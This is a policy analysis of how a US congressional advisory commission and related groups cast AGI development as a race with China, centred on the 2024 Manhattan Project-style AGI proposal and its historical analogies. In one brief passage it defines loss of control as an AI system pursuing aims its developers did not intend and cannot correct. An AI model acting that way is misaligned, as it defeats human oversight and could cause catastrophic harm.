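# How US congressional commissions and their successor groups cast AGI as a race with China

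## The bodies and the terms

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress set up to monitor the security implications of trade with China, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists the proposal first among the ten recommendations that the commission's members considered most important.

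The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group, and a House of Representatives committee on China have argued along similar lines. Of the three groups, only the House committee consists of elected politicians, and none can make law.

### The Commission

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, just after granting China permanent normal trade relations. That change cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization and ended the yearly review of its trading status. In Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US China Commission* (2026), Randall Schriver, the current chair, traces the Commission to the trade decision. Mike Kuiken, the vice chair, said in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch.

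The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, still reflects that origin. The Commission must monitor, investigate and report on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. It must cover eleven subjects, from weapons proliferation to the safety of imported food. AI is not on the list, which Congress last rewrote in 2014, so commissioners address it under related subjects such as technology transfer, Chinese military planning and cyber operations.

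The Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate each appoint three of the twelve commissioners, according to the USCC's *Fact Sheet*. Each party always holds two of those posts, so each party picks half the Commission. Commissioners serve renewable two-year terms and must know national security and US-China relations. Most are former officials or congressional staff. The current members listed in the USCC's *Commission Members* include a former assistant secretary of defense (Schriver), a historian, the head of a firm that surveys China's economy, and a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House.

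The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. In 2024 it heard 59 expert witnesses and received briefings, some of them classified, from government agencies and outside experts. Its annual report, about 800 pages long, is due by 1 December. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that congressional staff spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat", while commissioners look for more distant problems. The latest report, the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI include security assessments for Chinese open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses. The Commission also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing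 capacity the United States needs.

Each commissioner has one vote. All twelve approved the 2024 report, and all twelve approved the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) a year later. But members voted on each report as a whole. The 2024 report made 32 recommendations, on subjects as different as AGI and the customs exemption for low-value parcels, so a member could approve it without much enthusiasm for any one of them. Robin Cleveland, the chair at the time, mentioned AI once when she presented the report, alongside semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology, and did not mention AGI (*Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, 2024).

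The Commission has limited powers. It may hold hearings, take testimony under oath and obtain information from the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies. But the statute has no subpoena clause, so companies can decline to testify. The Commission's recommendations do not bind Congress or the president. Schriver accurately called Congress "our client" in the USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

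Headlines that credited "Congress" with the AGI proposal were therefore wrong. One example is The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, although the article itself correctly attributed the idea to a commission. Congress acts through votes of its two chambers, and neither had voted on the AGI program; only the Commission's twelve appointees had. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission calls itself a "legislative branch commission," but that branch also includes bodies such as the Library of Congress, whose advice is not an act of Congress.

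Commissioners can still influence law indirectly, when a legislator puts one of their ideas in a bill. Kuiken's example is the BIOSECURE Act, a proposal to restrict federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, which he said began as the Commission's idea. He belongs to the Commission, so he is not a neutral source on its influence. For other China measures, such as the screening of American investment abroad, he credited both the Commission and members of Congress.

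### NSCAI, SCSP and the House China committee

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was also a federal commission, but a temporary one that Congress created in 2018. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued for its records, and a federal judge ruled that the laws on public records and open advisory meetings applied to the commission.

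The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private non-profit organisation that Eric Schmidt founded in 2021 to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Schmidt funds it, and it has no official mandate. Legislators do not appoint its leaders, the law does not require it to report, and it cannot compel anyone to testify. Its experts may know as much as any federal commissioner, but they speak for themselves and for SCSP, which pays them.

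The third body is a select committee of the House that deals with American competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the House China committee. The House voted to establish it on 10 January 2023. *Anti-China Ineptitude of US Politicians Goes against Historical Trends* (Nie, 2023) reported the vote with disapproval in a Chinese newspaper. The committee's members are sitting representatives. *美国对华政策重构过程中的国会* (陈 and 周, 2024), a Chinese case study of the committee, describes four kinds of activity: legislative proposals, hearings, investigations and research reports. Unlike the Commission, the committee can issue subpoenas, and in April 2025 it used them to demand information from three Chinese state-owned telecom companies. It has no authority to take up bills. Its members introduce bills as any representative may, and the House's standing committees handle them.

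| Body | Who appoints its members | Who pays | Powers | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC (since 2000) | Party leaders in both chambers, three members each | Congress | Hearings, sworn testimony, requests to agencies; recommendations only | Congress, which can change or end its mandate; federal rules for advisory committees |
| NSCAI (2018–2021) | Leaders of congressional committees; secretaries of defense and commerce | Federal government | Study and recommendations only | Congress and the president; public-records and open-meeting laws |
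| SCSP (since 2021) | Itself | Eric Schmidt | Those of any private group: research, events, persuasion | Its board and funder; the general law on non-profits |
| House China committee (since 2023) | The Speaker, in consultation with the minority leader for the minority's seats | Congress | Hearings, investigations, subpoenas; cannot take up bills | The House, and voters every two years |

Some people have held roles in more than one of these bodies. Kuiken advises SCSP while serving as the Commission's vice chair, and he sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. Another commissioner, Jonathan Stivers, was until recently the Democratic staff director of the House China committee. These overlaps are a reason to count agreement among the three bodies as less than three separate findings, though they don't prove that one body copied another.

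### How Beijing sees the Commission

China's government treats the Commission as an opponent. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2025* (2025), Mao Ning said the Commission "always harbors ideological bias against China and has no credibility to speak of". She was answering a question about a passage in the 2025 report on a Chinese disinformation campaign against French Rafale fighter jets. Critics of that passage were partly right. In the USCC's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025), the Commission admitted errors about which Chinese aircraft the campaign was meant to promote, what French intelligence had said, and whether Indonesia had stopped buying Rafales. It kept the main charge, that China took part in the campaign, and added sources for it.

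In July 2026 a delegation led by Schriver and Kuiken spent about a week in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the Commission's first official visit to China in seven years. It had asked to see officials, scholars and industry leaders in AI, robotics and biotechnology. It met Chinese officials, think tanks and some business representatives. But "we were not able to secure many of the meetings we sought", Kuiken said in the USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), including meetings with some of China's leading technology companies, and he called that "itself a data point".

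Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that observers saw the refusals as a sign of a more selective Chinese approach to AI diplomacy. The Chinese news site 观察者网 quoted two of them in *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026). Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, thought Beijing regarded the Commission as a participant in policy, so a frank conversation carried risk for little gain. David Zhang of Trivium China, a policy research firm, pointed out that anything an executive said could appear in the annual report as grounds for the next restriction. If they are right, the refusals reflect how companies weigh American sanctions and are very weak evidence of how advanced their AI is.

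China's embassy in Washington welcomed the commissioners' visit and said it hoped for a more balanced American view of China, according to 观察者网's *时隔多年访问中国后，美反华机构：以后我们每年都要去中国* (2026). The commissioners say they want to return every year.

When the Commission called for an AGI program in 2024, it had not made an official trip to China for five years. Its foreign travel that year was to Taiwan and Japan. The staff also learned about China from open sources, and Kuiken told ChinaTalk that he was amazed at how much they could find there. But as the delegation left in 2026, he said that too much of the American debate about China "runs on assumptions that are a few years out of date".

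### AGI, races and risk

Beijing has also criticized the House China committee. After the committee's first hearing in 2023, the Macau Daily Times reported, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning demanded that its members give up their "zero-sum Cold War mentality". In a zero-sum contest, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. The two countries can compete over AI without the contest being zero-sum, but the wording of the reports tends to blur this distinction.

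In a competition, more than one side can succeed. If an American and a Chinese drug company each bring out a good cancer drug, both make money and patients have two drugs. A race has a finish line and only one winner. Roald Amundsen's party reached the South Pole in December 1911, so when Robert Scott's arrived five weeks later it could no longer be first. AI development is a race in this sense only if there is some point at which a country can be said to have arrived, and if arriving first brings a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit that a country arriving a year or two later cannot get.

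"Race framing" means describing AI development as a contest that one country wins and the other loses, so that policy is judged mainly by speed relative to the rival. If a safety test delays a new model by six months, a developer in a competition loses some sales, but a country in a race might lose everything, and almost no precaution seems worth the delay. The Commission's 2024 text uses both terms. The Commission held a hearing on technology "competition" and then recommended a program for "racing to" AGI.

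The Commission's definition of AGI sets two different standards, which leaves the end point of the race unclear. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the ordinary meaning. It then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in nearly every field. A system that could do the work of a competent accountant, programmer or lawyer might meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. Two officials reading the same recommendation could therefore disagree about whether the United States had already built AGI.

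"Catastrophic risk" here means the chance that AI causes mass death, or a lasting loss of human control, through accident, misuse or conflict. Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct. It could happen to an American or a Chinese developer, including the first to build AGI. Catastrophic risk does not include a loss of markets or influence to China, however serious.

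## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like AGI program

The Commission's AGI recommendation is about 130 words long and contains an aim, a definition of AGI and two requests. The Commission asks that Congress give the executive branch the power and money to sign long-term contracts with AI companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies top priority. The wording is the same in the summary volume, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and in the technology chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*.

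### The aim and the definition

The Commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The word "China" does not appear in the recommendation, but the rival is identified in the rest of the chapter, where the Commission argued that a country with a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor".

"Acquiring" is harder to define. It could mean that a federal agency would own or control the first AGI, as the Air Force owns a bomber it acquires. Kuiken seemed to have this in mind when he told Axios in February 2025 that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability". But the Commission also described the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which the country could achieve without its government acquiring anything. For example, an American company could build AGI with private money and rent it to customers around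 the world, with federal agencies getting the same access as any other customer. The recommendation is compatible with buying a product, subsidizing companies or running a federal laboratory, so Congress would have to choose among them.

The Washington Times (2024) described the goal differently, as AI that would "surpass anything China has created". That target depends on China's progress, so the United States could meet it with systems far short of AGI, then no longer meet it a year later because a Chinese company had released something better.

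The two halves of the Commission's definition of AGI set different standards. A system that only matched ordinary professionals in every field would be "as good as" people and so meet the first half, but it would not "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", as the second half requires.

The two halves still set different standards even if "human capabilities" in the first half means the capabilities of the best humans. A system that tied with the world's best in every field would pass the first half but fail the second, because it would surpass nobody. The second half is also very strict, since a system fails it if even one person still does better at a single task.

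Because "and" joins the two halves of the definition, the natural reading is that a system must satisfy both. The program's goal would then be superintelligence, and spending would continue long after machines could do most office work. An official who wanted to declare success early could cite only the first half. Large contracts would depend on which reading prevailed, and the Commission did not assign anyone to decide.

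MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted a version of the report's definition in which AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", and The Washington Times printed the same verb a week after the report's publication. Both of the Commission's documents now use "surpass". Two outlets are unlikely to have made the same copying error, so the Commission probably corrected its text after release, though it may have circulated both wordings from the start. "Usurp" means to seize a position without right, and was almost certainly a slip. Changing the verb to "surpass" does not resolve the problem with the definition's two halves.

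### Contracts and money

Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and an agency may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided. With multiyear contracting authority, however, an agency can sign for several years of purchases, which Congress funds as they fall due. If the money stops, the government pays a cancellation charge. A company that needs three years to build a data center may prefer such a contract to a larger one that could lapse after a year, because lenders can count on the income.

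The Commission wanted this authority to be "broad" and the funding to go to "leading" AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". It set no limit on the commitments and did not ask that companies compete for them. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission had stressed partnerships between government and business but offered no specific investment strategies. Kuiken told Axios that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners "sort of left that to the executive branch". He cited the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project as models and described both as contracts with industry, although the Army ran the Manhattan Project.

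OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and a likely recipient of the program's money, had called for more government funding of AI a week before the report came out, according to Tong. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who explained the proposal to Reuters, was then a senior advisor to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts. These facts don't make the proposal wrong, but they make its failure to mention competition more serious, since rules on who may bid and how the government picks a winner are the usual protection against favoritism.

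### The DX rating

The second request was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that let the government's urgent orders go ahead of other customers' orders. DX is the higher of the system's two ratings. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders.

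The government first approves a program as necessary for national defense. An agency or one of its contractors then places an order marked with the rating and a required delivery date. A supplier that normally sells the product must, with some exceptions, accept the order, and it may not charge more than it would an ordinary customer. If it cannot meet every delivery date, it reschedules its other work to meet the rated ones. It also passes the rating on when it orders parts from its own suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain.

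Suppose a chip maker can deliver 10,000 AI processors in June. In January, a cloud company ordered 8,000 with no rating. In March, a contractor building radar for the Air Force ordered 3,000 with a DO rating. In April, a laboratory in the AGI program orders 6,000 with a DX rating. The laboratory gets its 6,000 and the radar contractor gets its 3,000. The cloud company gets the remaining 1,000 and waits for the rest, even though it ordered first. If the laboratory had ordered 9,000, the radar contractor would have received only 1,000 and the cloud company none. If the chip maker could deliver 17,000 in June, it would fill all three original orders on time and the ratings would make no difference.

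A rating therefore determines whose orders are filled first. It does not produce more chips or provide money, although MeriTalk described it as giving AI programs "top funding and resources". It is most useful when a few urgent orders have to overtake many ordinary ones, but the Commission proposed it for "items" in the "AI ecosystem". USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) later defined that ecosystem as everything involved in developing, deploying and using AI, including talent, governance and funding. The commissioners can't have meant to put a DX rating on governance, but even if "items" covers only chips, servers, cooling equipment and power supplies, a great many orders would qualify. If three AI laboratories each place a DX order for 6,000 of the 10,000 processors, the rating cannot rank them against one another, so the supplier goes by the delivery dates, and the radar contractor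 and the hospital that needs a transformer wait behind all three.

The DX rating also would not apply to the factories where the shortage is often worst, because American priority rules do not bind factories in Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest contract chip manufacturer, and the Commission's glossary lists Nvidia and AMD as customers. The government could require Nvidia to serve a DX customer first from the chips it receives, but it could not require TSMC to make Nvidia's chips before Apple's.

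In the same chapter, the Commission also asked Congress to consider restricting or banning certain energy equipment from Chinese-controlled suppliers if it allows remote servicing or monitoring. This equipment includes transformers, grid batteries and backup batteries for industrial sites. There may be good security reasons for a ban, but for some years it would reduce the supply of transformers and backup batteries that the AGI program's data centers would need. Helberg told Reuters that energy was a significant bottleneck for training large models. He suggested faster permits for data centers, but the AGI recommendation does not include this, and a DX rating would not provide the permits.

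### What the Commission left out

The recommendation includes no budget, lead agency or deadline. It doesn't assign any official to test whether a system counts as AGI, and it sets no conditions on security or safety.

The Commission has been more specific about other subjects than about the AGI program, both in 2024 and in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). An advisory body may reasonably leave details to legislators, however, since appropriations committees decide budgets and a bill would have to name an agency.

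| | AGI program (2024) | Another of the Commission's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | "Associated funding", no amount | Quantum computing (2025): "significant funding", no amount |
| Lead body | None; the secretary of defense assigns the ratings | Export controls (2024): a task force under the national security advisor, with its own budget and staff |
| Deadline | None | Quantum computing (2025): 2030 |
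| Test of success | The two-part definition of AGI | Quantum computing (2025): an advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science |
| Safeguards | None | Renting advanced AI chips to Chinese customers (2025): identity checks and reports of suspicious activity |

The Commission habitually leaves out budgets, so the missing budget is not a fault particular to the AGI proposal. The missing safeguards are a more serious omission because they affect whether the program could achieve its aim. A trained AI model is a file of numbers. If Chinese intelligence officers copied that file, the American lead would end and China would have an AGI funded by American taxpayers. A program meant to reach AGI first therefore needs rules on who may handle the file and where.

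The recommendation also sets no standard for safety. Its only standard of performance is that companies should work "at a pace and scale consistent with" American leadership. A program manager who held back a system for six months because it behaved strangely in tests would do badly by that standard, and nothing else in the text would support her decision.

### Where the idea came from

The technology chapter drew on expert consultations, open-source research and a public hearing. The hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), took place on 1 February 2024, nine months before the report. Its three panels covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology, and China's commercial progress in emerging technologies. The nine witnesses came from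 research institutes, a law firm, a commission on biotechnology and two technology companies, Feroot Security and Govini. Neither company builds large AI models, and no witness came from a leading AI developer.

Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing with Michael Wessel, did not mention AGI in his opening statement, but he described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, from finding a weakness in software to locating tanks in a satellite image. He argued that because China has about four times as many people as the United States, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military if its workers became as productive as American ones. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that "technology dominance should be our north star". This argument explains much of the later proposal's urgency.

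The arithmetic is right, but it supports a different policy from the one the Commission adopted. To keep its economy larger than China's, the United States would have to keep its output per person more than four times China's indefinitely. Reaching AGI a year or two earlier would not secure that, because productivity depends on how widely firms use a technology, and Chinese firms could catch up by adopting AGI later, as they did with electricity and the mobile phone. By Helberg's argument, the United States would have to keep China behind permanently, which is much harder than winning a race and would give China's leaders a strong reason to resist. He also compared Israel with Nigeria, which has over 21 times Israel's population and large oil reserves but a smaller economy, and said that the reason was technology. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show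 that technology alone made the difference.

Kuiken seems to have proposed the AGI program. He told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". He is not among the seven commissioners listed in the transcript of the February hearing, but he had joined by November. By his account, then, he made the proposal after the hearing and before 11 October 2024, the report's cutoff date, so the February witnesses could not have commented on it.

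He argued for the program by telling the other commissioners, as he recalled to Axios, to expect a surprise at any moment about how far China had come. The United States, he said, should not wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. Governments have often misjudged how fast a rival was moving, and a program that takes years to start has to begin before anyone can be certain. But if a lack of evidence that China is close to AGI is no reassurance, then no evidence could ever be reassuring, and the same argument would justify a crash program in any technology where a surprise would hurt. A policymaker still needs to estimate how likely the surprise is and what the program would cost.

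The published chapter does little to fill that gap. AGI does not appear in its abstract or its key findings. According to the findings on AI, the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while China is "having mixed success" across the key parts of the competition. The chapter also lists the "expected inefficiencies" of China's state-directed research, alongside its successes in building up new industries, and cites the atomic bomb project of 1964 as an early example of Chinese techno-nationalism. The Commission then asked Congress for a state-funded program modeled on an atomic bomb project. This request can be reconciled with the chapter's criticism of state-directed research, since American contractors would have more freedom than Chinese state laboratories, but the commissioners did not explain how the American program would avoid the same inefficiencies.

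### How the commissioners defended it

When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". He added that "China is racing towards AGI", a claim about Chinese intentions that critics immediately disputed. His historical claim is modest, since he said only that such shifts "can often" happen, and he named no cases. It would support investing heavily in AI, but it would support a race to AGI only if being first to AGI matters more than using it well.

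By the time Axios interviewed Kuiken and Schriver, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American investors and officials with a model close to the best American ones. When Axios asked whether this had increased their sense of urgency, Kuiken repeated his argument about surprise, which DeepSeek had made easier to believe. Schriver thought the timing of the disclosure was "really quite helpful" because the new Trump administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek was good evidence that a Chinese company could follow closely behind American leaders, but weaker evidence that winning a race to AGI would bring a lasting advantage, since being first is less valuable if a rival can catch up so quickly.

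Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that most people would prefer the American government to have it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That preference is easy to share, but it concerns who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it. If the developers cannot correct the system, it matters much less who owns it. Kuiken also accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them, without saying who should do so or when.

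Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, answered the question about regulation. He thought the administration wanted to free companies to innovate but was not "completely allergic to regulations", so the lack of rules did not worry him yet. He would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Both commissioners treated the danger of falling behind as the reason to begin the program. Neither argued that the risks of AGI were small, but they treated them as something to handle once the program was under way.

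### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The Commission did not publicly repeat the proposal in 2025, and that year's technology chapter contains no public recommendation for an AGI program. The chapter's first recommendation, the position the AGI program held in 2024, is a single sentence referring Congress to a classified annex on "advanced technology competition" with China. The annex might concern AGI, chips, or something else.

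Quantum computing replaced AI as the national race. The Commission asked for a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with it. AI now appeared in parentheses: "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would gain a "likely persistent advantage" in intelligence and targeting. The reasoning had hardly changed, with Kuiken's argument from surprise now put in writing and applied to quantum computers. The Commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work, and that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences". It also warned that the United States might permanently lose its advantage in robots and other autonomous systems.

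On AI itself, the Commission recommended controlling advanced chips with tracking technology and by renting them to foreign customers instead of selling them. Above a certain level of performance, foreign customers could use American chips only over the cloud, and Chinese customers could do so with a license and identity checks. This is a plausible way to monitor a competitor, but it would be a strange concession in an all-out race to AGI, since competitors need computing power most.

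The 2026 report has one chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", on what the Commission sees as China's bid to control every layer of AI technology from chips to trained models, and another on how China turns data into an economic and military asset. Radio Free Asia's account of the recommendations includes an "American data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data, but no AGI program. A news summary of 30 recommendations can leave some out, so the omission is only suggestive. Kuiken's own emphasis had shifted by August 2026, when the Commission published a paper on Chinese data policy. He called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网, a Chinese news site hostile to the Commission that was retelling a Reuters story. The Commission's AI glossary, published in October 2026 to give Congress a common vocabulary, has entries for "AI slop"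 and "frontier models" but none for AGI, which appears only in a note on what Chinese scientists hope to achieve with robots.

The AGI program was the Commission's first priority in 2024 but was not among its public technology recommendations in 2025. The Commission has not publicly withdrawn the recommendation, and omitting it from a later report does not cancel it. But the Commission does repeat proposals it still wants Congress to act on. It called for tighter screening of foreign investment in 2017, 2023 and 2025, and it repeated its 2024 proposal on quantum technology in a larger form in 2025. The omission of the AGI program therefore suggests that the commissioners were less committed to it than its 2024 ranking implied.

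## The Manhattan Project as a model, and what the government did

The phrase "Manhattan Project-like program" implies an argument by analogy: a crash program gave the United States the atomic bomb in about three years, and AGI may matter as much as the bomb did, so a crash program is the way to get AGI. This argument works only if AGI development today resembles the wartime project in the ways that made it succeed. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that other analysts have compared AI with electricity, which no government developed as a single project.

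### The wartime project and AI companies today

The US Army took over atomic bomb research in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. His organization made enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. It spent about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money, and tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. Within days of his appointment, Groves secured the right to assign AAA, the highest wartime supply priority. This is a precedent for the Commission's request for a DX rating.

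The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government was the only buyer for the plutonium made there. AI companies have customers around the world and far more money than the Manhattan Project had. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. That is seven to ten times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, and the forecast proved too low. The Pentagon's contracts with four leading AI developers in mid-2025 were worth up to $200 million each, which is too little to let it dictate what the companies build.

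Groves could hide whole towns, and most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. But everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that an AGI project's power use would reveal it. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the computers over several states would not help, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable.

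The wartime physicists also had a known physical goal. By 1942 they understood that enough uranium-235 or plutonium in one place would explode, and the hard part was making enough of it. More than four-fifths of the money went into the plants that made it. AI development may be similar. Harris and Harris describe the leading developers' plan as a simple recipe of more computing power and automated research, with no need for new conceptual breakthroughs. If the developers are right, money and construction could speed up AGI as they sped up the bomb. However, the test in New Mexico showed beyond dispute that the bomb worked, and AGI has no comparable test.

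Ownership is a larger difference. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants, the plutonium and the finished bombs, and it hired companies and universities to run the work. Private companies own the leading AI models and can refuse the government's terms. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) mentions a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026.

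Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act would let the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of computing power. The government could then take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. She adds that it is debatable whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

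### Germany, the Soviet Union and intelligence on rivals

The two cases are most alike in their fear of a rival. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when it began. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, had stayed in Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

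But Germany was not close to building a bomb. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Speer paid only for modest research on reactors. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction that December, which German physicists never managed. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers that physicists had left in Strasbourg and learned from them how far behind the Germans were.

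The Manhattan Project did not slow down after it became clear that Germany had no serious bomb program. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had made little progress toward one of its own. By then officials had factories, a large workforce and $2 billion in spending to justify, and the country was still at war. An AGI program would probably be as hard to stop. If American intelligence learned in the program's third year that China had never seriously tried to build AGI, the agencies and contractors involved would have plenty of reasons to continue.

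American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, had helped by giving Soviet intelligence details of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviet device closely copied.

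Of these two mistakes, the Soviet one supports Kuiken's warning about surprise, and the German one supports those who doubt that China is close to AGI. Officials in 1942 or 1949 could not tell from fear alone which mistake they were making, and they needed better intelligence.

Writers who have studied a centralized AGI project also want better intelligence on rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate division to track rivals' progress and plan for events such as a foreign AGI, the theft of a model or a threat of military action. She also wants the project's leaders to be free to abandon the rush if they find they cannot build AGI safely. Harris and Harris are much more hawkish, but they too call intelligence on Chinese AI "a top priority", partly because it might give the United States the choice of not building superintelligence at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett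 and Scher, 2025) lists measuring the American lead among the questions that still need research. This matters for safety because the project's leaders would need to know the size of their lead to judge whether they could stop for six months without being overtaken.

### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of national technology programs also cite the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for COVID-19 vaccines. Congress would write a different law for each of these models.

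In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA, a civilian agency, did the work in public, and Congress voted on its budget every year. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo is therefore a model for an open program with a published deadline and a result anyone can check. It is also a precedent for pausing in the middle of a race. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than a year and a half while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. NASA still landed the first people on the Moon, in July 1969. But winning brought the United States mostly prestige, and the Soviet Union remained a rival in space and in nuclear weapons for two more decades. If building AGI first brought no more than that, it would not justify large risks.

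Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 and backed several companies at once. The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and it used priority ratings to get materials to the manufacturers. The companies kept ownership of their vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration still decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough for public use, after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. It authorized the first vaccine that December.

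Of the three programs, Warp Speed is the most like today's AI industry, and the Commission's requests for long-term contracts and priority ratings are closer to Warp Speed than to Los Alamos. But a Warp Speed for AGI would need an agreed way to test the product and an independent regulator with the power to keep it off the market, and the Commission asked for neither. Warp Speed was also aimed at a virus, not at a rival government that could respond with its own program.

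### What a government project would require

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. Many of them are anonymous, and the published text has long redactions. Readers therefore cannot check some of the most serious claims, such as the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer, though they can more easily assess the project's practical requirements.

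Harris and Harris share the Commission's fear of China, but they want the government to slow China's progress and protect American developers from theft before it pushes research forward. "Until we’ve secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they wrote. By this reasoning, a program without security rules, like the Commission's, could have helped China.

Good security would probably require new buildings. Several teams have studied whether existing data centers could resist a determined foreign government, and have preliminarily concluded that they could not. The Harrises toured one with former special forces operators, who identified an attack that could close a $2 billion facility for six months or more for $20,000 to $30,000. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would take years to fix, because many transformers contain Chinese parts,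 and a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers and could be used to interfere with them.

The Harrises concluded that if one department had to oversee the project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Companies would build the systems, and officials would supervise security, the control of the AI and the chain of command.

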